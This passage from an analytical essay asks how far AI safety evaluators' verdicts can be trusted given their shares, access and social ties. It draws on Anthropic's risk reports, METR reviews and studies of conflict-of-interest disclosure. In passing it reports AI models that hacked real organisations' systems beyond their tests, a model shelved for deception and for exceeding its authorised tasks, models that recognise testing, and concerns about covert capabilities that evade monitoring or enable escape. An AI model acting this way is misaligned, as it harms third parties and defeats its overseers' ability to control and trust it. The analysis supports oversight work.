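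Two episodes in a company with thousands of employees do not show that objecting usually ends in dismissal. Many OpenAI employees have openly disagreed with the company and stayed. Korbak and colleagues themselves mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 calling for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced AI. But they signed before the dismissals, so the petition cannot show whether staff have become more cautious since. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is also safer than being the only person who wants to stop a launch.

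Some researchers risk little by objecting. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, describes leading researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push executives to strengthen safety measures. Companies compete so hard for these researchers that a few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, sometimes with favourable vesting terms. A researcher whom every rival wants to hire loses little if she is dismissed, and her managers know it. Ruth has $1 million in unvested shares and a speciality that few employers need, so she would risk much more by raising the same objection.

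## Weighing an insider's judgement against what insiders know

Ruth's incentives are a reason to trust her judgement less, but her access also makes that judgement better informed. To compare these effects, suppose two other people also judge whether her model is safe. One is an embedded evaluator, an outsider whom the company has given access like an employee's, and he has nothing to gain from either answer. The other is a university virologist, who also has nothing to gain but has seen only what the company published.

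### How far a verdict of "safe" lowers the risk

How much a verdict should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is how often the judge gives that verdict when a model is dangerous, divided by how often the judge gives it when a model is safe. If the ratio is 1, the verdict is not evidence of either, because the judge is equally likely to give it in both cases. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

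Suppose that one in ten models at this stage is dangerous. The embedded evaluator says "safe" about 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio of his "safe" is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A 10% chance of danger is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives

1/9 × 0.21 = 0.023,

which is a probability of 2.3%. Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models, he passes 20 of the 100 dangerous ones and 855 of the 900 safe ones, and 20 is 2.3% of 875.

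Ruth has the same evidence, but she wants to find the model safe. Suppose she passes 99% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones. The virologist is unbiased but has to guess a lot, and passes 70% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones.

| Judge | Passes safe models | Passes dangerous models | Risk after "safe" | Risk after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | 95% | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
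| Ruth | 99% | 70% | 7.3% | 77% |
| Virologist | 70% | 50% | 7.4% | 16% |

A verdict of "safe" from Ruth is almost exactly as informative as one from the virologist. Losing an insider's knowledge can therefore weaken a judgement as much as losing independence does, and a government would gain nothing by replacing Ruth with the virologist if the answer was "safe".

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real AI evaluators, and Ruth's are harsh. If a stake moved the embedded evaluator's readings towards "safe" by the largest gap in the forensic experiment, he would pass about half of the dangerous models, and a model he called safe would have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. If it moved them half as far, the chance would be 3.7%. So if Ruth's bias is about as large as the one in that experiment, her verdict is still better than the virologist's. Reversing that order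 would take a larger bias or an outsider with better access.

None of the three verdicts would bring the estimated risk below 1%, the level at which the public in the earlier example would stop a launch. Two embedded evaluators who both said "safe" would bring it down to 0.5% if their mistakes were independent. If both ran the same sixty questions, they would tend to miss the same dangers, and the second opinion would add much less. The same problem arises if the virologist relies on a summary that Ruth wrote.

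### Alarms that cost the person who raises them

Ruth's stake again makes her alarm more credible than the embedded evaluator's. Her alarm raises the estimated risk to 77%, while his raises it to 64%. But she stays quiet about 70 of every 100 dangerous models, and he misses only 20, so her silence is a much weaker reason than his to allow a launch.

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the person who makes it, which makes it stronger evidence. American courts sometimes accept a second-hand report of such a statement when the speaker can't testify, on the theory that people seldom damage themselves by saying things they don't believe. Willingness to accept that harm is good evidence that the speaker is sincere but weaker evidence that the claim is accurate, since people can make great sacrifices for a mistaken belief.

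Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, gave up shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes a complaint by Coxon about both Anthropic and its competitors. His remaining shares in OpenAI would be a reason to doubt him if he had said that Anthropic was worse than OpenAI. But if governments believed his complaint, they would probably restrict OpenAI too, and his shares would lose value. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That admission deserves to be believed because it weakens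 his case and he could easily have left it out.

He was better placed to make some of the claims in his warning than others. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After three years of research at two of the leading companies, he should know what his colleagues believe. He also said that models often realise they are being tested, which other researchers can check. His prediction that companies under pressure to race will cut corners is plausible, but four months at Anthropic gave him only limited evidence for it, and nothing he saw there could have settled whether AI will kill everyone.

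A resignation is also weaker evidence about a company that has thousands of employees. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in a given year there is a 90% chance that somebody will publicly quit a careless AI company over safety, and a 60% chance that somebody will publicly quit a careful one over safety. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so one resignation should raise a 10% suspicion of carelessness to about 14%. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, but it was still one person's testimony.

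Companies can make statements against interest too. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

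OpenAI lost sales and gave its rivals more time by shelving the model, so its claim that the tests went badly is easier to believe than a claim that they went well would be. But it gave up less than it seems, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. And it needed to look careful two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

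If a company approves every model it builds, its approval is no evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI has now rejected at least one model that was nearly ready to sell, so its approval of the next one is some evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how many models with equally bad results OpenAI had approved before, which outsiders don't know.

### Warnings that serve the company

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that the model is very powerful. Coxon evidently expected people to suspect this motive, because he added that his claim was "not a marketing stunt". A general warning about AI can also help a large developer by building support for rules that it can afford to follow but smaller developers can't.

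Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced this suspicion in October 2026, when the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of the company's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which lists things the company did for safety at commercial cost. They include supporting a California law on advanced AI, filtering biological questions very strictly, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he believes that other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

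A company that wanted the publicity but did not believe the warning could have announced that its model was frighteningly capable and then sold it the same week. Holding back a finished model for months goes well beyond what the publicity requires, so it is fairly strong evidence that the people who made that decision were worried. A speech about human extinction is much weaker evidence, because it is about as easy to give whether or not the speaker means it.

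The same test applies to a company's reassurances. Calvin's list included a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress, and later walked back, about incidents in which its models had hacked strangers' systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. That explanation may be true, but Anthropic had good reason to prefer it either way, so the letter should hardly change anyone's mind. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

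### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A month before Coxon resigned, Anthropic raised its estimate of one of the risks he was worried about. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the catastrophic risks posed by the models the company had in mid-July. One of them is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with powerful access might, for example, sabotage safety research or escape the company's control. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report in February.

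The main reason for the change came from outside the company, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later confirmed.

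Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it was now less certain. A company that gives itself a worse rating than its reasoning requires is speaking against its own interest, but Anthropic gave up little here, since a rating of "low" did not oblige it to stop using the models. The change is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. He would have been inclined to say "medium", and nobody could show that either he or Anthropic was wrong.

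The reasoning behind the rating is easier to examine. Anthropic bases it on eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without the company's monitoring detecting it. Several of the other claims depend on this one. If models can't hide misbehaviour well, Anthropic's having seen nothing catastrophic is good evidence that nothing catastrophic is happening, but it is very weak evidence if they can. Anyone can follow this logic without trusting Anthropic, but only people with access to the models can test the first claim. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

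Mowshowitz became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading the arguments, because he assumed they were the best Anthropic could find and had expected better. This is a clever way to learn from an interested party. Ruth's company has every reason to make the strongest case for safety that its evidence allows, so if the case is weak, there probably isn't a stronger one. But a company may have to leave out its best evidence to protect secrets, and readers who use this method will judge a company more harshly for publishing a detailed argument than for publishing a confident paragraph. Mowshowitz allowed for the second problem by giving Anthropic credit for disclosing bad news it could have withheld.

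### What Anthropic had not looked at

Outsiders knew more than Anthropic, which built the model, about the incident that did most to change the rating. When Anthropic published its report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British institute's tests. This matters because the case for trusting insiders depends on their having seen more than anyone else.

Anthropic had also been slow to examine its own records. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have been able to reach the internet. It found three cases in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, the nonprofit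 evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had evidence of these break-ins for months without knowing it. In the table's terms, it was closer to the virologist than to Ruth. The later search was thorough and the company published the embarrassing result, which counts in its favour. But someone relying on an insider's judgement should find out what she has read as well as what she is allowed to read. If Ruth has 6,000 transcripts and three weeks, she has probably read a small sample and used software to search the rest.

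### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report and agreed both times that the risk was low. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz sums up the result in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

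METR had much better access for the other review, including a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could take over AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to manage. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic believed that it had not quite reached that threshold.

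Anthropic had nothing to lose by agreeing that the risk was low. Admitting that it had crossed the threshold would have been awkward, because the company had said which protections it planned to have in place by then. These included ambitious security research and a system for logging and analysing all critical AI development, and Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing them. So the company and its reviewers disagreed about the threshold, where the company had more to lose, as one would expect if motivated reasoning had influenced its judgement.

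METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it added up to. Readers can't form their own view, because Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published version. But the assessment suggests that access alone won't settle such questions, since two honest people can read all of the evidence when it is this ambiguous and still reach the answers they started with.

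Earlier reviews had also accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, with some reservations, that the risk of sabotage by two older models was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) criticised the strength of the reasoning in a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

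METR's May 2026 review was the harshest. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

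One miscounted answer doesn't prove bias, but it is the kind of mistake that goes unnoticed when people check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones, as Ruth did with the bug in her scoring. Anthropic's staff may also have known more than they conveyed in the company's survey, since people who work with a model all day can have a good idea of what it can't do.

METR's agreement is reassuring about the models it reviewed, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is a biased judge. Suppose all the models in these reviews were safe, and METR and Anthropic were right about them four times in a row. In the table, the embedded evaluator passes 95% of safe models, so he would get four in a row right 81% of the time. Ruth, the biased judge, passes 99% and would do so 96% of the time. A run of correct reassurances is therefore slightly more likely to come from her. The two differ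 much more on dangerous models, so a reader who wants to know which kind of judge Anthropic is will have to see how it rates those.

### What secrets do to the people who hold them

Daniel Ellsberg's warning to Henry Kissinger came up in connection with Leo Gao's complaint that company staff overrate what insiders know. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg recounts telling Kissinger that once he had access to secret material, he would stop listening to people who lacked it. Kissinger would at first feel like a fool for having held opinions without it, but within weeks he would think everyone else was a fool. He would also have to hide what he knew, and would be too busy managing what other people believed to learn from them.

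An AI evaluator also has secrets to protect. Suppose the virologist tells Ruth that her team's questions about one step in growing a virus are out of date, because a recent paper has made that step much easier. Ruth can't discuss the questions. She thinks seeing the transcripts would reassure the virologist, and she lets the subject drop.

The embedded evaluator would be right to give little weight to the virologist's poorly informed guess about the model as a whole. If she has concluded that the model is safe, and the remaining risk is 2.3%, the virologist's opinion that it is dangerous should raise the risk only to 3.8%. But the virologist's remark was about viruses, a subject on which the virologist is the insider. Ellsberg's warning applies when people who know more about one question conclude that they have nothing to learn about the others.

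People inside AI companies can also make one another more afraid of competitors. Coxon told Mills there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Staff who rarely talk frankly with anyone at a rival company have few chances to find out whether the rival is as reckless as they imagine.

### The incentives of critics

Critics can lose their independence too, since some would be worse off if a danger turned out to be small. A campaign group that has raised money to stop a catastrophe would find it hard to tell its donors that the latest model is fine. Amodei thanked Calvin for his work and said the public benefits from "people whose job is to scrutinize" AI companies. He was probably right, but people with that job will find it easier to justify their work to an employer when they have complaints to report than when they have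 found nothing wrong.

Suppose a campaigner calls 90% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 60% of safe ones. The campaigner's alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it raises a 10% risk to just 14%. If the campaigner calls a model safe, however, the risk falls to 2.7%, almost as low as after the same verdict from the embedded evaluator. Reassurance from someone inclined to worry is valuable for the same reason as an alarm from Ruth.

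Mowshowitz expects AI that automates its own development to end very badly by default, and he disputes many of Anthropic's arguments. Yet he calls catastrophic harm in the near term "clearly still unlikely", though less unlikely than people would like to think. His statement is better evidence about the July models than the same words in a company's press release would be, even though he had no private access to the models.

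Funding can make a critic harsher or gentler towards an AI company. A donor who has spent years warning about AI may prefer to support people who agree. Anthropic recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and any group hoping for a grant from such a fund would have a reason to go easy on the company, and perhaps to hope that its share price rose.

Outside evaluators may have friends at the companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' standards of independence. METR disclosed these ties itself, even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation, so there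 is little reason to doubt them. They are a reason to give slightly less weight to METR's agreement with Anthropic and slightly more to its disagreement.

### Discounting the same bias twice

The 7.3% risk that remains after Ruth says "safe" already accounts for her $2 million in shares. The shares are part of the reason she passes 70% of dangerous models in the table, compared with 20% for the embedded evaluator. Raising the risk figure because of her shares would therefore count them twice.

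Counting the bias twice can cause a large error. Ruth's bias raises the likelihood ratio of "safe" from 0.21 to 0.71, a factor of about 3.4. Applying that factor again would raise the ratio to 2.4 and the risk to 21%, so her statement that the model is safe would double the estimated chance that it is dangerous. That could be correct only if she passed dangerous models more often than safe ones, which is unlikely even for a badly biased evaluator with the transcripts in front of her. If a reassurance makes a model seem more dangerous than before, something may have been counted twice.

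Ruth's shares, career, friends at work and belief in the company's mission may all pull her towards "safe", but they don't justify four separate discounts of the size found in the forensic experiment. Each incentive makes a convenient conclusion more attractive, and once she has reached that conclusion, another reason to like it may change very little. If somebody has estimated her error rate from her past verdicts, the estimate already reflects every incentive she had at the time.

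A company's risk report raises the same problem, because its overall rating may rest largely on Ruth's. A reader who marks down her rating for bias, and then marks down the report for relying on her, has counted the same bias twice. The report deserves a further discount only for choices other people made, such as leaving out one of her tests or softening her wording.

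## Changing the pay and position of staff who judge safety

Ruth's employer can change her incentives, while people who read her verdict can only adjust for them. The employer decides how to pay her, what she has to declare, whom she reports to and how easily it can dismiss her. Changing any of these would address some entries in her inventory but not others, and one or two of the changes could make her judgement worse.

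### Cash instead of equity

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay risk evaluators in cash. He wrote that nearly everyone whose job was to raise the alarm would lose a great deal of money by raising it. In his view, the companies were getting this basic matter wrong while people worried about AI spent years debating much more elaborate ways to make it safe.

Suppose Ruth's salary is $300,000 and another $500,000 of her equity vests each year. Under Scholl's plan she would get $800,000 in cash, and bad news about the company would no longer reduce her pay. She would still own the $1 million in shares that have already vested. If the company were listed, she could sell them only when she knew nothing important that investors didn't, or on dates she had set when that was true. An evaluator's job is mostly to find out important things before investors do, so the company would do better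 to have her sell the shares before she starts.

Paying staff in cash also doesn't reduce what they would lose if dismissed. Say Ruth's next best job, at a government institute, pays $200,000. If her company dismissed her today, she would lose $1 million in unvested equity and $200,000 in salary over the next two years. If it paid her the same total in cash, she would lose $600,000 a year for two years, which is also $1.2 million. Cash breaks the link between her pay and the share price, but a very well-paid job is hard to risk whether it pays in cash or equity.

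One objection to Scholl's proposal was that companies might not be able to afford it. Mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies were earning $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so a company with a thousand of them would need roughly another $600 million a year in cash. Someone replied that only a few of those people evaluate risk. That reply is even stronger at today's prices. Anthropic's compensation costs average nearly $1.3 million per employee per year. If two-thirds of that is equity, replacing it with cash would take about $855,000 a person, which comes to $4.5 billion a year for all 5,300 employees and about $26 million for a team of thirty evaluators. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). It would also keep the shares it would otherwise have given the evaluators.

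If the share price rises tenfold, engineers who joined on the same day as Ruth will become rich and she won't. The company can't promise to match their gains, because then her pay would depend on the share price again. Evaluators would have to accept that they might end up with far less money than their colleagues, and some good ones would refuse the job.

A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. An engineer who joined Ruth's team for a year would need to give up equity and then start earning it again, which would discourage people from moving in either direction. Executives are a bigger problem because they usually make the final decision and own far more of the company than Ruth does. Paying her in cash protects her advice, but the executives who receive it remain as conflicted as before. For this sort of reason, one participant in the discussion wanted to end equity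 for all technical and policy staff, but doubted that companies could afford it.

### Whether an alarm should cost the person who raises it

Another participant agreed with Scholl but gave the opposing argument. If Ruth owns as many shares as her colleagues, they can see that she loses money by stopping a launch, so they have reason to think her concern is sincere. They may also accept an unwelcome decision more readily from someone they consider one of them. They might see an evaluator on a special contract as working for a rival group.

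A critic objected that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take whatever action it had already committed to at that level of risk. In the critic's view, if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much she has sacrificed, the company's system for managing risk is broken. The first participant agreed, but didn't expect AI companies to have working systems, and thought it was hard to specify the right actions in advance.

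They disagreed about the stage at which alarms fail. Evaluators talk themselves out of raising some, and managers ignore others. The rates in the earlier table of judges allow a rough comparison. Out of 100 dangerous models, Ruth with her stake calls 30 dangerous, while a neutral evaluator with the same access calls 80. If managers acted on 90% of Ruth's alarms, they would hold back 27 dangerous models. They would hold back as many by acting on only 34% of the neutral evaluator's alarms.

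Those rates assume a strong bias, however. If Ruth's stake shifted her readings by only half the largest gap in the forensic experiment, she would call about 66 of the 100 dangerous, and managers would have to act on about three-quarters of the neutral evaluator's alarms to do equally well. They might well act on fewer. The comparison also makes cash pay look better than it is by assuming that it would make Ruth neutral, when advisers on flat fees in the experiments by Moore and colleagues still favoured their own side. So the costly-signal argument is serious only if the bias from equity is small.

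Whether evaluators should hold shares also depends on whom they need to persuade. A colleague who hears "this is bad for my shares as well as yours" knows what the evaluator is giving up. Members of the public often don't, and many suspect that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. One person in the later debate about Anthropic therefore thought that shares might help an employee persuade people inside the company, but that anyone speaking to outsiders should be as visibly free of conflicts as possible. Since people inside the company make release decisions, this is some reason to let evaluators keep their shares, but the public also has to decide whether to believe the company's risk report.

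Some people suggested paying evaluators nothing until somebody proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone without other income, and an evaluator who was short of money would be easy to influence. It also might never reward Ruth for a correct alarm that stopped a release, because there might never be proof that she was right. Another idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely made life much better. Ruth would then lose more money in a disaster, but she would also get nothing if nobody built the technology, so she would still have a reason to hope that the work continued.

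### Carlsmith's decision to take equity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, where he led a team that studied the risks of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also said he would try to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave the company or see its shares fall, though he recognised that the incentive from equity might still distort his views.

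Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl argued that someone whose job includes evaluating how a model should behave ought to first make sure he won't lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe to continue.

Carlsmith accepted that equity would give him a real conflict of interest. It might bias his beliefs about safety, or it might leave his beliefs intact and give him a reason to act against the world's interests. He agreed that refusing the shares would go a long way towards preventing both, and would also let outsiders see that he had no such stake. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, but he acknowledged that his reasons were partly selfish, since he also wanted the security and freedom it would bring, including money for his own projects, his family and perhaps children.

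He planned to accept the equity for now, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give it up later if his role or the wider situation made that seem right. None of it had vested yet. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. One option was for companies to pay safety staff the same amount in cash. If companies wouldn't do that, expecting safety staff to refuse equity would mean asking them to take a very large pay cut, which could drive away strong researchers who care about money as well as safety.

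The plan's weakness is that Carlsmith will decide later, when he has held the shares for longer and may have more to lose by selling. If the equity does bias him, it could bias his view of whether owning it matters. He could reduce this danger by writing down in advance what would make him sell, such as taking part in a decision about whether to release a model, and asking someone outside the company to hold him to it.

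An Anthropic employee then defended owning shares. They had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever considering their own equity while doing so. They had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity, and said that somebody really driven by the value of their shares would put more effort into avoiding tax. They thought a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more, and that merely choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably has at least ten times the effect.

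Somebody answered the employee that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee conceded that outsiders had every right to be sceptical. They claimed only that equity was a tiny part of the pressures biasing them, which also included a high-status job, a wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know.

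The experiments by Moore and colleagues support both of them. Advisers' valuations depended much more on which side they were on than on how they were paid, which is roughly what the employee would predict. But the advisers also badly underestimated their own bias, so an employee's failure to notice any bias in themselves is weak evidence that they have none. Nobody has run the experiment with several million dollars at stake.

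Companies may still have reason to change equity even if the employee is right that it is the smaller influence. Another participant agreed that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably compromises a person more than shares do, but concluded that safety staff should refuse the shares and also make a plan for dealing with the friends. A company can change a contract in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to change its evaluators' social lives.

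### Pledging shares to charity

Giving the shares away looks like a compromise, since the employee takes the pay but not the profit. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. The employee who defended owning shares said the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later one's, and that their own pledge was legally binding.

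A matched pledge can make an evaluator care more about the share price. Suppose Ruth worked under the early terms and pledged half of her $2 million in shares. She would keep $1 million, and her charities would be due $4 million, including the match. A 5% fall in the price would cost her $50,000 and the charities $200,000. Without the pledge, it would have cost her $100,000 and the charities nothing. If she values a dollar for her charities at more than 25 cents in her own pocket, the pledge gives her more reason to want a high share price. Under the newer terms, the break-even point is 50 cents.

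Selling the shares would end the exposure, whoever gets the proceeds. But Canelakes notes that many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, the value of what employees have promised to good causes rises and falls with the share price. One estimate put Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later, at $87.64, the same estimate would have been $144 billion. The founders' own pledges are even less binding. The company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they don't remove the founders' personal stake.

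The Anthropic employee raised another problem, which also applies to Scholl's proposal. The employee's colleagues hold far more equity and will give much of it to similar causes, so someone who cares about those causes wants Anthropic to succeed whether or not they own shares. The employee guessed that giving up their own shares would reduce that wish by only about 1%. If this is right, paying an idealistic evaluator in cash would remove her selfish interest in the share price but hardly reduce her unselfish one.

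### Declaring the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to have Ruth declare her shares at the top of her report so that readers can take them into account. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) points out that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Yet disclosure has made advice worse in several experiments.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the disclosure of advisers' incentives in an experiment with jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation, 147 students took part. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for a more accurate guess. In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was high, and in one of those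 groups a note in large bold type disclosed this to the estimator.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a declared conflict $24.16. Advisers also recorded what they privately thought each jar was worth. With a hidden conflict they added $3.32 to that figure, and with a declared one they added more than $7. Estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset the larger exaggeration, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators'.

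Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and that disclosure makes them feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), reports similar results with house prices. When advisers had to declare their interest, some exaggerated less, but a larger number exaggerated more. Sah later repeated the main house-price experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. She found little or no effect on the people they advised, although the combined results of the two experiments show that disclosure left those people with less money.

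Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the person they advised picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people took it if the adviser hadn't disclosed the interest and 81% if the adviser had, even though disclosure made them trust the advice less. They felt that refusing would look like an accusation. Ruth's managers could be in the same position if she declared her shares and then told them in person that the model was safe. People resisted better when they decided in private, had time to think, or heard about the conflict from somebody other than the adviser. The company could therefore send managers the list of shareholdings separately and have them decide the next day.

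Disclosing a conflict of interest works much better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers told people how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When advisers had no choice about their incentives, disclosure raised the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and one that rewarded a high guess. 63% took the conflicted payment when nobody would find out, but only 33% did when they had to disclose their choice, and the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8. Advisers who turned down the conflicted payment earned less on average, and most gave ethical reasons for their choice.

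So an AI company that gives every evaluator equity and makes them declare it would recreate the conditions under which disclosure backfired. If the company let evaluators choose between equity and cash of equal value, and published their choices, many might choose cash. But the stakes in the experiment were $5 or $10, and nobody knows how many evaluators would choose cash while their colleagues' shares were rising.

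There is also reason to doubt that declaring her shares would lead Ruth herself to exaggerate. The advisers with the coins knew they were inflating their figures, while she may sincerely believe hers. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Calories and conflict*, Sah's research suggests that disclosure reminds people of the norms of their profession. Disclosure may therefore improve advice where the norm is to put the client first, as in medicine, and worsen it where people expect one another to look after themselves. Evaluating AI is too new a profession to have settled norms. But Ruth's sincerity would also limit the benefit of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, and that it protects much less against bias the adviser doesn't intend.

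Readers of a declaration need to know how much to adjust for it. "The evaluator owns $2 million in shares" is alarming, but it doesn't tell them whether to double the estimated risk or add a tenth to it. Taha and Petrocelli found in *Disclosures About Disclosures* that people discount conflicted advice more if they learn that the law required the disclosure, apparently because a voluntary disclosure makes the adviser seem honest. Discounting more helps only where people would otherwise discount too little, and the students who marked down a paid consultant almost as heavily as a fraud were already discounting too much.

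### Keeping conflicted people out of the decision

Federal law makes it a crime for an official in the US executive branch to take part in a matter that affects her own finances, with an exemption for up to $15,000 in the shares of a listed company. If Ruth were such an official, she would have to sell her $2 million in shares or take no part in the decision.

Recusal would be hard to copy inside an AI company. Nearly everyone who understands the model owns shares, and if all of them stepped aside, the decision would fall to people who had never tested it. As a compromise, Ruth could run the tests, hand over the transcripts and answer questions, while somebody without shares rated the risk. That would take the most subjective step away from her. But she would still have chosen the sixty test questions, and the person rating the risk might never learn about the ones she left out.

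William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes a less demanding rule in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wants any decision that carries some risk of disaster to involve at least some people who have no conflict of interest. He doesn't think excluding the rich and powerful is enough, because people who have put a lot of time into building something, and into making it safe, find it hard to think critically about what could go wrong with it. On that view, Ruth would have a conflict even if she owned nothing.

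Adding one person without a conflict of interest is easier than removing everyone who has one, but it may achieve very little. If four shareholders and one outsider decide by majority vote, the shareholders can outvote the outsider every time. The outsider needs a veto, or at least the right to publish a dissent. Saunders was uneasy about OpenAI's early plans because the chief executive could override the group that advised him on safety. He also pointed out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member and then used its old exit agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government.

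### A different boss and a safer job

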